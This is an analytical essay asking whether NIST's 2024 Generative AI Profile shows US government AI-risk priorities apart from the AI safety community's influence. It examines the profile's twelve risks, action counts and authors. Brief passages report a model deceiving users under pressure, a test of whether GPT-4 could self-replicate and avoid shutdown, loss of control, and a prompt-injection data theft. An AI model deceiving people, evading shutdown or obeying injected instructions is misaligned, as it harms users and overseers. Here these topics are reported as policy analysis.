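# NIST's Generative AI Profile as Evidence of What Government Prioritises Without AI Safety Staff

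## The question, the agencies and the terms

The Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile (NIST AI 600-1) is a US government guide to the risks of generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images, code and similar material on request. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, published it on 26 July 2024. It covers twelve risks, including false output, bias and help with weapons, and recommends voluntary steps that companies and public bodies can take against them. President Joe Biden requested the profile in an executive order of October 2023, and NIST based it on a general guide to AI risk that it had released earlier in 2023.

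The profile also bears on why governments prioritise some AI risks over others. In the same period the British and American governments founded AI safety institutes, small technical offices that test advanced models. Both institutes concentrated on a few severe dangers, chiefly weapons, cyberattacks and (more in Britain than in the United States) AI systems that escape human control. Some of their leading staff came from the AI safety community, the researchers and organisations whose main concern is severe harm from advanced AI. These recruits may have brought their priorities with them, or ministers and presidents may already have wanted this work done and hired people who knew how to do it. It is hard to tell which from the institutes' history alone, because they got their staff and their task at the same time.

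### What a baseline is

A baseline is an estimate of what would have happened without the influence under study. Suppose a restaurant owner hires a chef from a fishing port, and within a year half the menu is fish. The chef may be the cause, or fish may have become cheap that year, or the owner may have wanted more fish and picked the chef for that reason. If the owner has a second restaurant across town, with the same suppliers and a chef who has worked there for twenty years, its menu can serve as a baseline. If that menu has also shifted to fish, the new chef probably mattered less than it seemed.

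The US AI Safety Institute (the US institute) opened inside NIST and recruited from outside government. The profile came from another part of the agency and was written mostly by measurement staff and invited researchers. The institute has since been renamed, but in a March 2026 briefing NIST (2026) still divided its AI work between the institute's successor and the Information Technology Laboratory, whose web pages house the agency's AI risk guidance. A reader might therefore treat the profile as a record of what the US government would have worried about had it hired nobody from the safety community.

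How far that works depends on how similar the two offices were apart from their staff, starting with their tasks. An office ordered to write a general risk guide for any business will cover privacy and copyright whatever its staff think about weapons. This is a difficulty at NIST. In a summary of its AI work, NIST lists the drivers of that work as mandates from Congress, executive orders, federal policies, the needs of industry, researchers and other agencies, and, last, its own expertise. When instructions determine what a document covers, differences between two documents may reflect only differences in their instructions.

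The documents should also date from about the same time. NIST released its general guide in January 2023, when ChatGPT was two months old, and the same people would have written something different eighteen months later. The profile meets this condition because the US institute issued its first draft guidance, on the misuse of AI models, the day the profile came out.

Information is harder to match. The US institute planned to test the most capable models directly and send its findings to their developers. A tester who has watched a model give useful advice about a pathogen has a reason for worry that a colleague elsewhere in NIST does not have. That worry would come from evidence, but a reader of the institute's documents could easily mistake it for a belief the tester already held.

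The comparison also requires the staff to differ, and they were only partly separate. *NIST Unveils Draft Guidance Reports Following Biden's AI Executive Order* (Miller, 2024) reports that NIST drew on a public working group of more than 2,500 volunteer experts when it drafted the profile. The US institute meanwhile ran a consortium of over 280 organisations. *AI Innovation Lab* (Tabassi, 2024), a briefing by NIST's chief AI advisor, reports that one of the consortium's working groups dealt with risk management for generative AI, which is also the profile's subject. Members of the safety community could therefore have contributed to the profile as volunteers or commenters. If they did, the profile already contains some of their concerns, and a comparison with the US institute would understate their effect there.

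Staff from outside the AI safety community have leanings too. In its April 2024 draft plan for international AI standards, NIST favoured standards only where a "science-backed body of work exists", as Miller notes. People who work by that rule will be slow to write about a danger that nobody yet knows how to measure. If NIST gave such a danger little room, its staff may have thought it unimportant, or they may have had nothing they considered solid enough to publish.

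### NIST and its framework

NIST belongs to the Department of Commerce and has no regulatory powers. It develops measurement methods, tests and technical standards, which companies adopt because they are useful or because a customer or another agency insists on them. McBride (2024), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Must Not Undermine NIST’s Integrity*, argues that the agency has kept its standing for over a century by keeping politics out of its science. In a keynote for the American National Standards Institute, NIST's Schlenoff likewise described the agency as a "neutral convener" of people with disparate views about AI. Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Miller that NIST was "notoriously underfunded, understaffed", and that its work to a six-month White House deadline was "really quite heroic". A neutral convener with few staff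 and a deadline is likely to write down what its many contributors can agree on, so a NIST list may not be a ranking of what its staff feared most.

The agency's main publication on AI risk is the AI Risk Management Framework 1.0 of January 2023 (the framework). Congress had told NIST to produce it. It is voluntary, and NIST wrote it for any organisation that designs, develops, deploys or uses AI. It sorts the work into four functions:

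- **Govern** is the setting of policies, responsibilities and habits by which an organisation handles AI risk at all.
- **Map** is the work of establishing what a system is for, whom it affects and what could go wrong.
- **Measure** is the testing and tracking of those risks, with numbers where possible.
- **Manage** is the decision about which risks to act on first, followed by the action itself and by plans for when something fails.

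A hospital that buys software to read scans would govern by naming someone responsible for it, map by asking which patients the software might serve badly, measure by checking its error rate on those patients, and manage by restricting or dropping it if it made too many errors. The four functions do not favour one kind of harm over another. NIST calls a document that applies the functions to a particular technology or sector a "profile", hence the name of the 2024 guide.

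### The executive order and the US institute

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on the "safe, secure, and trustworthy" development and use of AI, on 30 October 2023. Until President Donald Trump revoked it in January 2025, it was the source of most of NIST's new AI tasks, which Tabassi lists with their deadlines. Besides the generative AI profile, NIST had to produce guidance on secure software development for generative AI and for "dual-use" models (the order's term for large general models that could pose serious security risks), guidelines for red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave), a report on authenticating synthetic content, a plan for global standards work, and guidelines on a privacy technique. It also had to begin talks with companies that sell synthetic nucleic acids, the made-to-order DNA and RNA needed to build some pathogens. The President had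 therefore given NIST a biosecurity task, regardless of its staff's background.

Vice President Kamala Harris announced the US institute in November 2023, days after the order, and the Commerce Department placed it in NIST. By June 2024 it had offices in San Francisco and Washington. That month its director, Elizabeth Kelly, presented its plans alongside Tabassi. The institute would test frontier models, write guidance and do research, focusing first on capabilities that could threaten national security. Kelly drew the staff from "frontier labs, academia, and government". The argument for the institute was largely economic, that safety leads to trust, trust to adoption and adoption to innovation. NIST uses similar language about all its work.

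The main dates, most of them from Tabassi's chronology, run as follows.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 2023 | NIST releases the framework |
| March 2023 | NIST opens an online resource centre on trustworthy AI |
| June 2023 | NIST forms its public working group on generative AI |
| 30 October 2023 | President Biden signs Executive Order 14110 |
| November 2023 | Vice President Harris announces the US institute |
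| December 2023 | NIST asks the public for information to help with its tasks under the order; the window closes in February |
| February 2024 | The US institute names the members of its consortium |
| 29 April 2024 | NIST publishes four drafts for comment, including the profile |
| May 2024 | NIST announces ARIA, a programme to assess the risks and impacts of AI |
| 2 June 2024 | Comments on the drafts close |
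| 26 July 2024 | NIST publishes the final profile, on the order's deadline; the US institute publishes its draft misuse guidance |

NIST had its working group on generative AI four months before the order and five months before the institute existed. This supports using the profile as a baseline, because the agency had taken up the subject before anyone could have recruited for the institute. The end of the timeline supports this less, because NIST had under eight weeks between the close of comments and publication, which left limited room to rethink its list of risks.

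### Who belongs to the safety community

The safety community includes METR, which tests how far AI agents can carry out long tasks on their own; Apollo Research, which looks for deceptive behaviour in models; and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has warned for about two decades that AI beyond human ability could be catastrophic. The label leaves out many people who study discrimination, privacy or labour conditions and who would reasonably say that they also work on making AI safe. Leaving them out isolates one possible influence on government and implies no judgement about which harms are worse. Membership is less clear in other cases, such as a biologist with a career in pandemic preparedness who joins an AI company to test what its models know about viruses.

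The boundary became a public dispute in March 2024, when NIST staff reportedly threatened to resign over the appointment of Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, to lead the US institute's safety work. They were said to object to Christiano's links with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and that has funded much AI safety research. This account comes from an opinion piece by McBride, which cites a VentureBeat article with anonymous sources, so it is weak evidence of how many staff objected. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington and a critic of the movement, instead blamed language in Biden's order, saying that NIST "has been directed to worry about these fantasy scenarios".

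If Bender is right, the safety community's influence reached NIST through the White House. Both offices worked under the same order, so anything the safety community won in its drafting would have affected the profile as well as the US institute. Comparing the two offices could detect the effect of the institute's recruits, but would miss any effect the safety community had on the White House.

Frontier risk means severe harm from the most capable AI models, chiefly through weapons, cyberattack and loss of control, in which AI systems act against human intentions in ways that people cannot correct. These dangers have different histories. American officials have tried to keep nuclear weapons knowledge out of the wrong hands since the 1940s, and the international ban on biological weapons took effect in 1975. An official from that tradition needs no contact with the safety community to be alarmed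 that a chatbot can explain how to culture a pathogen. The US institute's present remit also emphasises established security concerns. On its current NIST web page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the institute commits to focusing on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", and to working with the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and the intelligence agencies. Loss of control is not among those examples.

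So a government document that mentions weapons is weak evidence that the safety community contributed to it. Loss of control is a better marker, because before 2023 that concern was much less common among officials than among safety researchers. It is still imperfect, since many senior AI scientists have come to share the concern without belonging to any of these organisations.

### Why federal pages now write "super intelligence"

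Federal web pages, including NIST's, now call AI "super intelligence", or SI. President Trump ordered the change on 29 September 2026 in Executive Order 14434. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he had argued at the UN General Assembly the week before that "artificial" made the technology sound fake, and had then held a social media poll in which 65% of more than 50,000 votes went to "super intelligence" over "superior intelligence". *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) quotes the White House's formal reason, which is that the new name "more appropriately captures the promise, potential and rapidly advancing capabilities" of the technology.

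The new term covers the same systems as the old one. The order defines SI using the definition of artificial intelligence already in US law, a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of objectives that humans set. This includes systems as simple as a spam filter. Researchers use "superintelligence" for AI that surpasses the best human minds in virtually every field, and anyone who reads a NIST page with that meaning in mind will misread it. The law firm Wiley Rein (2026) points out in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence” and Signals Potential Federal Legislative Changes* that existing statutes, regulations, contracts and grants keep their wording, though the order also starts work on a new definition for Congress to consider.

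Agencies have followed the order unevenly. Giella found a State Department page that introduces an initiative as an effort on "Super Intelligence" and then uses "AI" four times. NIST explains on its computer security site that it is updating its communications and that many of its earlier publications use the older term. The US institute has changed its name twice. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it in June 2025 as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), according to NIST's news pages. By 12 October 2026, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) was using its present name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The profile predates the order and keeps "Artificial Intelligence" in its title.

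## What the Generative AI Profile says about its twelve risks

About ten of the profile's sixty pages describe the twelve risks, about thirty-four hold tables of recommended steps, and the rest are the introduction, appendix and references. The profile and the framework share a main title, so a citation to NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* refers to the profile if dated 2024 and to the framework if dated 2023.

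### The twelve risks and their order

NIST included only risks that it considered new with generative AI or made worse by it. It named some after the harm, some after what is harmed and some after the cause, so the list mixes damage to ecosystems with bad arrangements between people and machines. The table restates NIST's definitions in plain words and gives an example of each risk from the profile's longer discussion.

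| No. | Risk | Definition in plain words | Example from the profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | CBRN Information or Capabilities | Easier access to knowledge or design abilities useful for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | A language model helps someone without scientific training to analyse and combine threat information that is already public |
| 2 | Confabulation | Confident but false output that may mislead people | A faulty summary of a patient's records leads a doctor to the wrong diagnosis |
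| 3 | Dangerous, Violent, or Hateful Content | Easier production of threatening, radicalising or hateful material, and of advice on self-harm or crime | People in distress confide in a chatbot and react badly to its unhelpful answers |
| 4 | Data Privacy | Leaks, unauthorised use or exposure of personal and sensitive data | A model works out a private fact about someone by combining scattered sources |
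| 5 | Environmental Impacts | Damage from the large computing resources that training and running models require | The carbon from training a single language model can equal that of 300 return trips by air from one coast of the United States to the other |
| 6 | Harmful Bias or Homogenization | Amplified social bias, worse performance for some groups or languages, and output that is too uniform | Image generators show too few women, racial minorities and disabled people when users ask for chief executives or judges |
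| 7 | Human-AI Configuration | Bad working arrangements between people and AI, including too much trust, too little trust and emotional attachment | An expert avoids a useful system out of aversion to algorithms |
| 8 | Information Integrity | Easier production and spread of content that blurs fact and fiction, including organised disinformation | A fake picture of an explosion at the Pentagon briefly pushes down the stock market |
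| 9 | Information Security | Easier cyberattacks with AI, and new ways to attack AI systems themselves | An attacker hides instructions in data that a system will retrieve, and so steals private information |
| 10 | Intellectual Property | Easier copying of protected work and exposure of trade secrets | A model reproduces copyrighted text that it memorised in training |
| 11 | Obscene, Degrading, and/or Abusive Content | Easier production of abusive sexual imagery, including of children and of adults who did not consent | Several common training datasets contained hundreds of known images of child sexual abuse |
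| 12 | Value Chain and Component Integration | Components from outside suppliers that nobody can trace or has properly checked | Wrong labels in a widely used test dataset distort the scores that buyers use to choose a model |

Of the Profile's twelve risks, CBRN and the half of Information Security that covers attacks made with AI overlap with frontier risk. None corresponds to loss of control. Most of the others are problems that a company lawyer, a hospital administrator or a newspaper editor would already have come across by 2024.

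The Generative AI Profile lists its twelve risks in alphabetical order, so CBRN's place at the top doesn't show how severe NIST considers it. The April 2024 draft confirms that the order is deliberate. DiAngelo (2024), in *What life sciences companies need to know about NIST's new AI guidance*, lists "Toxicity, bias, and homogenization" as the draft's eleventh risk. NIST later renamed that risk Harmful Bias or Homogenization, and it moved up to sixth. The new name is enough to explain the move, so it isn't evidence that NIST changed its view of discrimination.

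Summaries that follow the alphabetical order of the risks can seem to emphasise the ones listed first. Hogan Lovells' *Mitigating Generative AI Risks*, a law firm's note on the draft, starts its examples of the twelve risks with weapons information. NIST's announcement of the final version, *Department of Commerce Announces New Guidance, Tools*, gives cyberattacks, disinformation, hate speech and confabulation as examples for the profile, and mentions biological weapons only in the paragraph on the US institute's draft guidance. Press officers choose examples for many reasons, and the profile itself covers weapons.

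### What NIST counts as a risk

NIST uses the framework's definition of risk, a composite of how likely an event is and how large its consequences would be. Analysts often multiply the two, which makes a one-in-a-thousand chance of an accident that kills 100,000 people (100 expected deaths) a bigger risk than an accident that will certainly kill fifty. NIST does not specify how to combine the two quantities, and it gives no likelihood or magnitude for any of the twelve risks. It leaves the weighing to each organisation, which may wish to spend its effort according to how severe and how likely the harms are in its own case. A bank and a toy manufacturer would rank the risks differently while both using the profile correctly.

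Loss of control could qualify as a risk under this definition. People who worry about it typically think it has a modest probability and enormous consequences, and the definition allows for both. NIST acknowledges in the same passage that some risks are unlikely or "more speculative and therefore uncertain".

A page later, however, the Generative AI Profile limits its scope to risks that already had empirical evidence at the time of writing. This excludes, for example, "speculative risks that may potentially arise in more advanced, future GAI systems" (GAI is NIST's abbreviation for generative AI). The profile explains that some risks are unknown, others are known but hard to estimate, and the science of measuring AI is immature. It says future updates may include more risks.

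Under the evidence rule, a NIST drafter who thought AI escaping human control was science fiction and one who was deeply worried about it would both have looked for cases in which a deployed system acted against its operators in a way they could not correct. In July 2024, neither would have found a case that persuaded a sceptical reviewer, so both would have left loss of control off the list. An outsider therefore cannot infer from the omission which view the drafter held.

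We might learn more about them from the rule, because somebody chose it. Authors who thought loss of control was the most important danger could have argued for a different rule, such as one that included risks with little evidence if the possible harm was large enough. Nobody did so successfully, which suggests that no one with that view had much influence over the text. But a measurement agency would probably choose a rule like the Profile's whoever worked there, as NIST's preference for "science-backed" standards suggests.

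The profile's reference list includes some of the safety community's research, such as a 2023 technical report by Jérémy Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research, which showed a language model deceiving its users when put under pressure, and a 2023 paper by Toby Shevlane and colleagues on testing models for extreme risks. In the body of the profile, deception comes up chiefly under confabulation, where the concern is that a user will believe something false, such as a chatbot's claim to be human. NIST describes how, and to what extent, language models can deceive people as an emerging area of study. The profile does not discuss whether a model might mislead the people who are supposed to supervise it.

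Some of the recommended steps would nevertheless help against a system that slipped out of control. One is for organisations to make sure they can deactivate their systems when necessary. Another lists "autonomous agents" among security threats, between reverse engineering and model theft. A third is to have a plan for halting development or deployment of a system that poses unacceptable risk. Engineers want an off switch on a lot of equipment, and none of these steps mentions AI that resists correction. A safety researcher would find several familiar tools in the profile, recommended for other reasons.

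NIST did not apply the evidence rule very evenly. In the weapons entry, which begins "In the future", NIST acknowledges that some of the capabilities described are beyond existing tools. The disinformation entry mentions threats from future models trained on new kinds of data. NIST included environmental damage although, by its own account, there was no agreed method for estimating it. The rule seems to have required some research on the subject, but not proof that the harm had occurred or an established way to measure it. On that reading, a determined author could perhaps have made a case for including loss of control too, citing the deception experiments. OpenAI's GPT-4 system card of March 2023, which is on the profile's reference list, also describes an outside assessment of whether the model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The assessors found it ineffective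 at all three, but the studies of biological help had also found little, and weapons still got an entry. The rule therefore left NIST some choice, and its own judgement may have played a part in the omission of loss of control, though the text does not show what that judgement was.

The safety community was not the only group whose concerns fell outside the list. Labour markets are not among the twelve risks, although NIST notes in a footnote that many studies had projected the effect of AI in general on jobs, while fewer had looked at generative AI. Trade unionists would therefore have as much reason as alignment researchers to complain about the selection.

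### The entry on weapons

The CBRN entry fills most of one page and is more cautious than its place at the top of the list suggests. It has two parts, one on language models and one on specialised scientific software.

NIST notes that much of the relevant biological and chemical knowledge is already public, but that language models might help people to analyse and combine it, especially people without formal scientific training. The question is then how much further someone gets with a model than without it, which is called uplift. NIST cites studies by OpenAI and the research institute RAND that compared people who planned biological attacks using the internet alone with people who also had a language model. From this research, NIST concluded that the models gave "minimal assistance beyond traditional search engine queries" and did not substantially raise the likelihood of an attack.

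NIST uses the same sort of comparison in a footnote to the entry on bias. It explains there that harm presumes some baseline that the AI makes worse, and that its examples are cases where a person ends up worse off than they would be without AI. Someone worried about weapons can accept this standard and still disagree with NIST about the result, because the comparison depends on who takes part and which model they use. Trained biologists may gain little from a chatbot that would help an amateur a good deal, and a test of a 2023 model is weak evidence about its successor.

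NIST next gives the main reason to doubt that better answers would lead to more attacks. Making a chemical or biological agent takes skill, materials and equipment, and a text model supplies none of the materials. How much AI matters therefore depends on what is stopping malicious people now. A good model removes the obstacle if they lack information, but if they lack hands-on laboratory skill, they may still fail even when a model explains the steps perfectly. NIST doesn't settle which obstacle matters more, and this is the main point in most disagreements about AI and biological weapons. People who think written instructions can replace much of an apprenticeship expect better models to help attackers a lot, while those who think laboratory skill passes mainly from person to person expect them to help little.

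The second part concerns chemical and biological design tools, which are specialised AI systems trained on scientific data, for example to propose new proteins or molecules. NIST writes that these may extend design abilities beyond what text-based models can offer, and that people should assess their potential for harm, including the design of new harmful agents, as the tools improve. Most readers will take design tools to be the greater concern, although the entry does not say so explicitly, because it describes the help from language models as minimal on the evidence and design tools as a possible route to capabilities that nobody yet has. Design tools are also most useful to people who already know what to do with a molecule, whereas a chatbot might bring an amateur up to the level of a student.

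NIST recommends monitoring how well AI tools can help plan CBRN weapons and whether generative systems are connected to relevant data and tools. These connections matter because a language model that can operate a design tool or order materials can do more than produce text.

Specialists were still asking for work on design tools months later. The Engineering Biology Research Consortium (EBRC), an association of synthetic biology researchers, replied to the US institute's revised misuse guidance of January 2025. EBRC's *Response to RFI on NIST AISI’s Draft Document* supports that guidance and asks the institute to characterise the risks of specialised chemical and biological tools better, and to develop mitigations that do not hold back innovation. The response is the opinion of people in the field and contains no test results, but it suggests that the guidance from the office with the security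 specialists had the same gap as the profile.

Evaluations since 2025 have been much less reassuring than the finding that language models give minimal help. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI each released models under stricter biological safeguards because they could no longer rule out that the models would seriously help a novice, and outside evaluators found models outscoring specialists on written questions about laboratory problems. These results are better evidence of knowledge than of practical ability, since correctly answering a question about a failed experiment is some way from producing a working pathogen, and neither company had shown that a novice could carry out an attack with a model's help. But the evidence rule would have allowed such results into the profile, so the same staff following it eighteen months later would probably have written a more worried entry.

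### The footnote that regroups the risks

NIST lists the twelve risks alphabetically, and its only other arrangement is a footnote that groups them by source. That grouping is based in part on the International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI, which the UK government commissioned and an international group of experts wrote.

- **Technical or model risks**, where the system malfunctions, take in confabulation, dangerous or violent recommendations, data privacy, value chain, and harmful bias.
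- **Misuse by humans** takes in CBRN, data privacy, Human-AI Configuration, obscene content, information integrity and information security.
- **Ecosystem or societal risks** take in data privacy, environmental impacts and intellectual property.

Data privacy appears in all three groups. This is defensible, because a model may leak personal data by malfunction, a criminal may extract it on purpose, and large-scale collection by the industry may erode privacy for everyone. Placing Human-AI Configuration under misuse is harder to defend. NIST defines it by excessive trust, excessive distrust and emotional attachment, and a lonely person who becomes attached to a chatbot is not misusing it in any ordinary sense.

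The footnote also seems to have been written in haste. It refers to "Dangerous or Violent Recommendations", the draft's name for a risk that the final list calls "Dangerous, Violent, or Hateful Content". The interim edition of the UK-commissioned report came out in May 2024, after the draft, so someone must have added the footnote during the revision and missed the change of name. The footnote's suggestion is optional ("One possible way"), and none of the tables of steps uses it.

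The interim report discussed loss of control among the risks from malfunction. NIST borrowed that heading but filled it with items already on its own list, leaving out loss of control. NIST had evidently seen that a government-commissioned report gave the subject several pages, so we can be fairly sure that it knew of the idea and still kept to its rule.

The regrouping doesn't rank the risks either. Misuse has six entries, malfunction five and society three, but these totals depend on how finely NIST divided each subject. For example, disinformation and cyberattacks each have their own entry, while hate speech shares one with incitement to violence and advice on self-harm.

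### Counting the suggested actions

The tables of suggested actions give a rougher but more detailed sign of where NIST put its effort. NIST labelled every action with the risks it addresses, so readers can count the actions for each risk.

In the action number GV-1.3-003, GV stands for Govern, the first of the framework's four functions, 1.3 is a subcategory on deciding how much risk management an organisation needs given its tolerance for risk, and 003 marks the third action listed there. The action is for an organisation to establish a test plan and response policy before it develops highly capable models, and to check periodically "whether the model may misuse CBRN information or capabilities" or offensive cyber capabilities. The quoted wording makes the model the one doing the misusing, which is probably loose drafting, since everywhere else in the profile the people with bad intentions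 are human. The right-hand column has two labels for this action, CBRN Information or Capabilities and Information Security, so it adds one to the total for each.

Section 3 of the profile contains 212 actions, with 58 under Govern, 39 under Map, 72 under Measure and 43 under Manage. The total is consistent with NIST's announcement of "just over 200". Some commentary gives a much higher number. For example, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Latest NIST Guidance Identifies Generative AI Risks and Corresponding Mitigation Strategies* (2024) puts the number in the final version at over 400, which fits the April draft.

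The table below counts an action once under every label it has. The 212 actions have 430 labels, about two each, so the first column of figures adds up to far more than the number of actions. Labels with small variations in wording, such as "CBRN Information and Capability", count as the standard label. One action also has a label that matches none of the twelve risks, "Civil Rights violations", and the table omits that label. The second column of figures counts the actions with only that row's label.

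| Risk | Actions with this label | Actions with only this label |
|---|---|---|
| Information Integrity | 73 | 24 |
| Human-AI Configuration | 58 | 17 |
| Harmful Bias or Homogenization | 57 | 13 |
| Information Security | 51 | 11 |
| Value Chain and Component Integration | 36 | 10 |
| CBRN Information or Capabilities | 31 | 0 |
| Dangerous, Violent, or Hateful Content | 31 | 2 |
| Data Privacy | 29 | 2 |
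| Intellectual Property | 28 | 1 |
| Confabulation | 18 | 4 |
| Obscene, Degrading, and/or Abusive Content | 14 | 0 |
| Environmental Impacts | 4 | 3 |

CBRN ranks in the middle, tied with violent and hateful content and with less than half the total for Information Integrity. At face value, this supports the view that government staff without ties to the safety community would have cared more about disinformation and bias than about weapons. The second column seems to support it further, since the top five risks keep their order and none of the 212 actions concerns CBRN alone.

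### Whether the counts measure concern

The totals for each risk are not worth much at face value, because NIST's labelling is uneven. One action is for organisations to have policies on data redundancy, including backups of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and its only label is Harmful Bias. An action on documenting risks that nobody can measure is labelled only Information Integrity, although it explicitly concerns every risk on the list. Human-AI Configuration appears on steps such as recording the instructions given to data annotators and sharing test results with whoever approves a release. Those steps involve humans and AI, as nearly everything in the profile does, but they have little to do with excessive trust or emotional attachment. A recommendation to use a testing environment such as Dioptra, software that NIST released on the same day as the profile,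 has seven labels and so raises seven totals.

The top of the table is also distorted, because much of Information Integrity's lead reflects the agenda of NIST's public working group. Of the 73 actions for Information Integrity, 36 mention provenance, meaning records of where a piece of content or data came from and who has altered it. Watermarks on AI-generated images are one example. Provenance was one of the four topics to which NIST had limited the group, and the Generative AI Profile acknowledges that its actions mainly address those topics. Without the 36 provenance actions, Information Integrity would drop from first place to fourth, behind bias, Human-AI Configuration and information security.

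Even if the labels were perfect, it would be unclear what a high count means. An organisation may write a lot about a risk because it is very worried about it or because a lot of good advice is available. These explanations predict different counts, at least at the extremes. If counts follow concern, the gravest harms should have high counts whether or not anyone knows how to prevent them. If counts follow the supply of remedies, established fields should have high counts and poorly understood problems should have low ones, however serious they are.

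The availability of remedies explains more of the table. Information security, which NIST introduces as a mature field with widely accepted practices, has 51 actions. Environmental damage, for which there was no agreed way to estimate the impact, has four. Confabulation, perhaps the most familiar fault of language models, has only 18, and several of those amount to testing the system and checking its citations. NIST describes confabulation as a natural result of how these systems work, and there would presumably be more actions for it if anyone had found a fix by 2024.

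Abusive sexual content is the clearest case of a risk whose low action count does not imply low concern. It has 14 actions, fewer than half as many as the vetting of suppliers. Child sexual abuse material is illegal, and the main steps against it are to keep it out of the training data and block it in the output, which take relatively few actions to describe. Supplier management involves contracts, inventories, approved lists, incident plans and termination clauses, each of which can be a separate action.

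Bias is harder to classify. It has 57 actions, and 24 of them fall under Measure, where NIST could draw on existing benchmarks and fairness metrics, which fits the supply explanation. But researchers developed those metrics because people were concerned about discrimination, and NIST had published its own work on bias in AI in 2022. Concern produces remedies over a few years, and the count then reflects both. A high count therefore probably indicates that somebody has cared about the subject for some time, but a low count is compatible with great concern about a new problem.

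The content of the actions for CBRN weapons is more informative than their number. Thirteen of the 31 CBRN actions, or 42 per cent, belong to Govern, compared with 27 per cent of all actions. CBRN appears on six of the seven actions in the subcategory on risk tolerance, which determines how strict an organisation will be. These include setting minimum standards that a system must meet before release and planning to halt development or deployment. Other CBRN actions include involving national security professionals, protecting whistleblowers, and withdrawing or retraining models that exceed set limits. Information security shares some of these actions and has others about switching systems off. The actions for intellectual property and environmental impact are less drastic.

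The profile gives little specific advice on preventing CBRN uplift. Only five of its 31 CBRN actions come under Manage. The concrete steps are to look for weapons information in training data and remove it where appropriate, check outputs, test whether the system properly handles requests about making weapons, and test whether users can get around its safeguards. Five of the 31 actions, including GV-1.3-003, pair CBRN only with information security, which would make sense to someone who saw both as questions of what a capable model might let an attacker do.

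This pattern looks like serious concern with few tools to address it. The Profile describes the help from existing models as minimal, yet it links most of its strictest measures to weapons, presumably because the consequences would be so bad if that assessment were wrong. Its own definition of risk would lead to this without any prompting from the safety community. This inference is modest because it rests on a handful of actions in a document with careless labels, but it is better supported than anything one could infer from CBRN's first place in the list or its sixth place in the count.

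## Who wrote the profile and what limited them

NIST credits the profile to "NIST staff and guest researchers" and names eight people. The evidence rule left them some choice about what to include, so their backgrounds may help explain why loss of control is missing. Their backgrounds also show how far the profile represents the judgement of career staff.

### The eight contributors

| Contributor | Work in 2024 | Background | Position at NIST |
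|---|---|---|---|
| Chloe Autio | AI policy consultancy | AI policy at the chipmaker Intel | Contractor |
| Jesse Dunietz | AI standards and international work | Research on language processing; AI and human rights at the State Department | Staff |
| Patrick Hall | Teaching at George Washington University's business school; own AI consultancy | Audits of AI systems for bias and other failures, often in finance | Outside researcher |
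| Shomik Jain | Research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) | Fairness in automated decisions | Outside researcher |
| Kamie Roberts | Co-author of NIST's plan for AI standards | Standards policy | Probably staff |
| Reva Schwartz | Lead on AI bias and on the ARIA evaluation programme | Forensic science at the US Secret Service | Staff |
| Martin Stanley | AI and cybersecurity research | Cybersecurity at two other federal agencies | Staff |
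| Elham Tabassi | Chief AI advisor | Fingerprint and image recognition, at NIST since 1999 | Staff |

Four of the profile's eight authors have biographies in the programme of NIST's *Unleashing AI Innovation, Enabling Trust Symposium* (2024), held two months after the profile came out. NIST labels Autio "(Ctr)", apparently for contractor, and Stanley "(Fed)", apparently for federal employee, in its publications database.

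So "career staff" describes only about half of the group. NIST's publication record lists Autio first, and the order is not alphabetical, so a contractor may have done more of the work than anyone else. The drafting team had closer ties to the AI industry than to the safety community. Autio's clients included the Defense Department, Fortune 50 companies and, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Chloe Autio* page, AI labs. None of the published biographies lists a job at METR, Apollo Research or a similar organisation.

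Several of the profile's authors belonged to another community, people who study bias and audit AI systems. Schwartz and Hall had already co-written two documents for NIST, a 2022 guide to managing bias and a 2023 glossary. Hall also co-founded a law firm that tested clients' AI systems for discrimination and privacy problems, according to his *Curriculum vitae*. One of Jain's 2024 studies, which appears on MIT EECS's *Shomik Jain* page, found that language models were inconsistent about whether to call the police when they analysed home surveillance videos.

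These people kept working together. *Reality Check*, a paper MIT lists among Jain's publications, argues for new ways of evaluating AI's effects in the world. Schwartz and Hall co-wrote it with Kyra Yee, who helped lead NIST's working group on generative AI, and Rumman Chowdhury, who co-founded Humane Intelligence, a non-profit whose board includes Autio.

The profile shows what the US government might worry about if it took advice from specialists in bias and auditing, rather than no outside advice. Their involvement may partly explain why 57 of the 212 actions concern bias. But NIST presumably invited Hall and Jain because it already had a programme on bias, so it is as hard here as at the US institute to tell whether the specialists shaped the agenda or were chosen to fit it.

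### Tabassi's two posts

Tabassi worked for both offices under comparison. On 7 February 2024, she became the US institute's first chief technology officer while remaining NIST's chief AI advisor (NIST, 2024). According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership*, she would lead the institute's main technical programmes and shape its evaluations of advanced language models. In April, NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute* still listed her as chief technology officer and named Paul Christiano as head of AI safety.

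NIST published the draft profile about two weeks after that April announcement, so one of its authors was a senior manager at the institute during the last months of drafting. It is less clear whether she still held that role on 26 July. In June she presented the work of NIST's AI Innovation Lab while Elizabeth Kelly presented the institute's, and her September biography doesn't mention the institute.

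Tabassi, Dunietz and Roberts also worked with Mark Latonero, the institute's head of international engagement, to write the standards plan that NIST issued on the same day as the profile.

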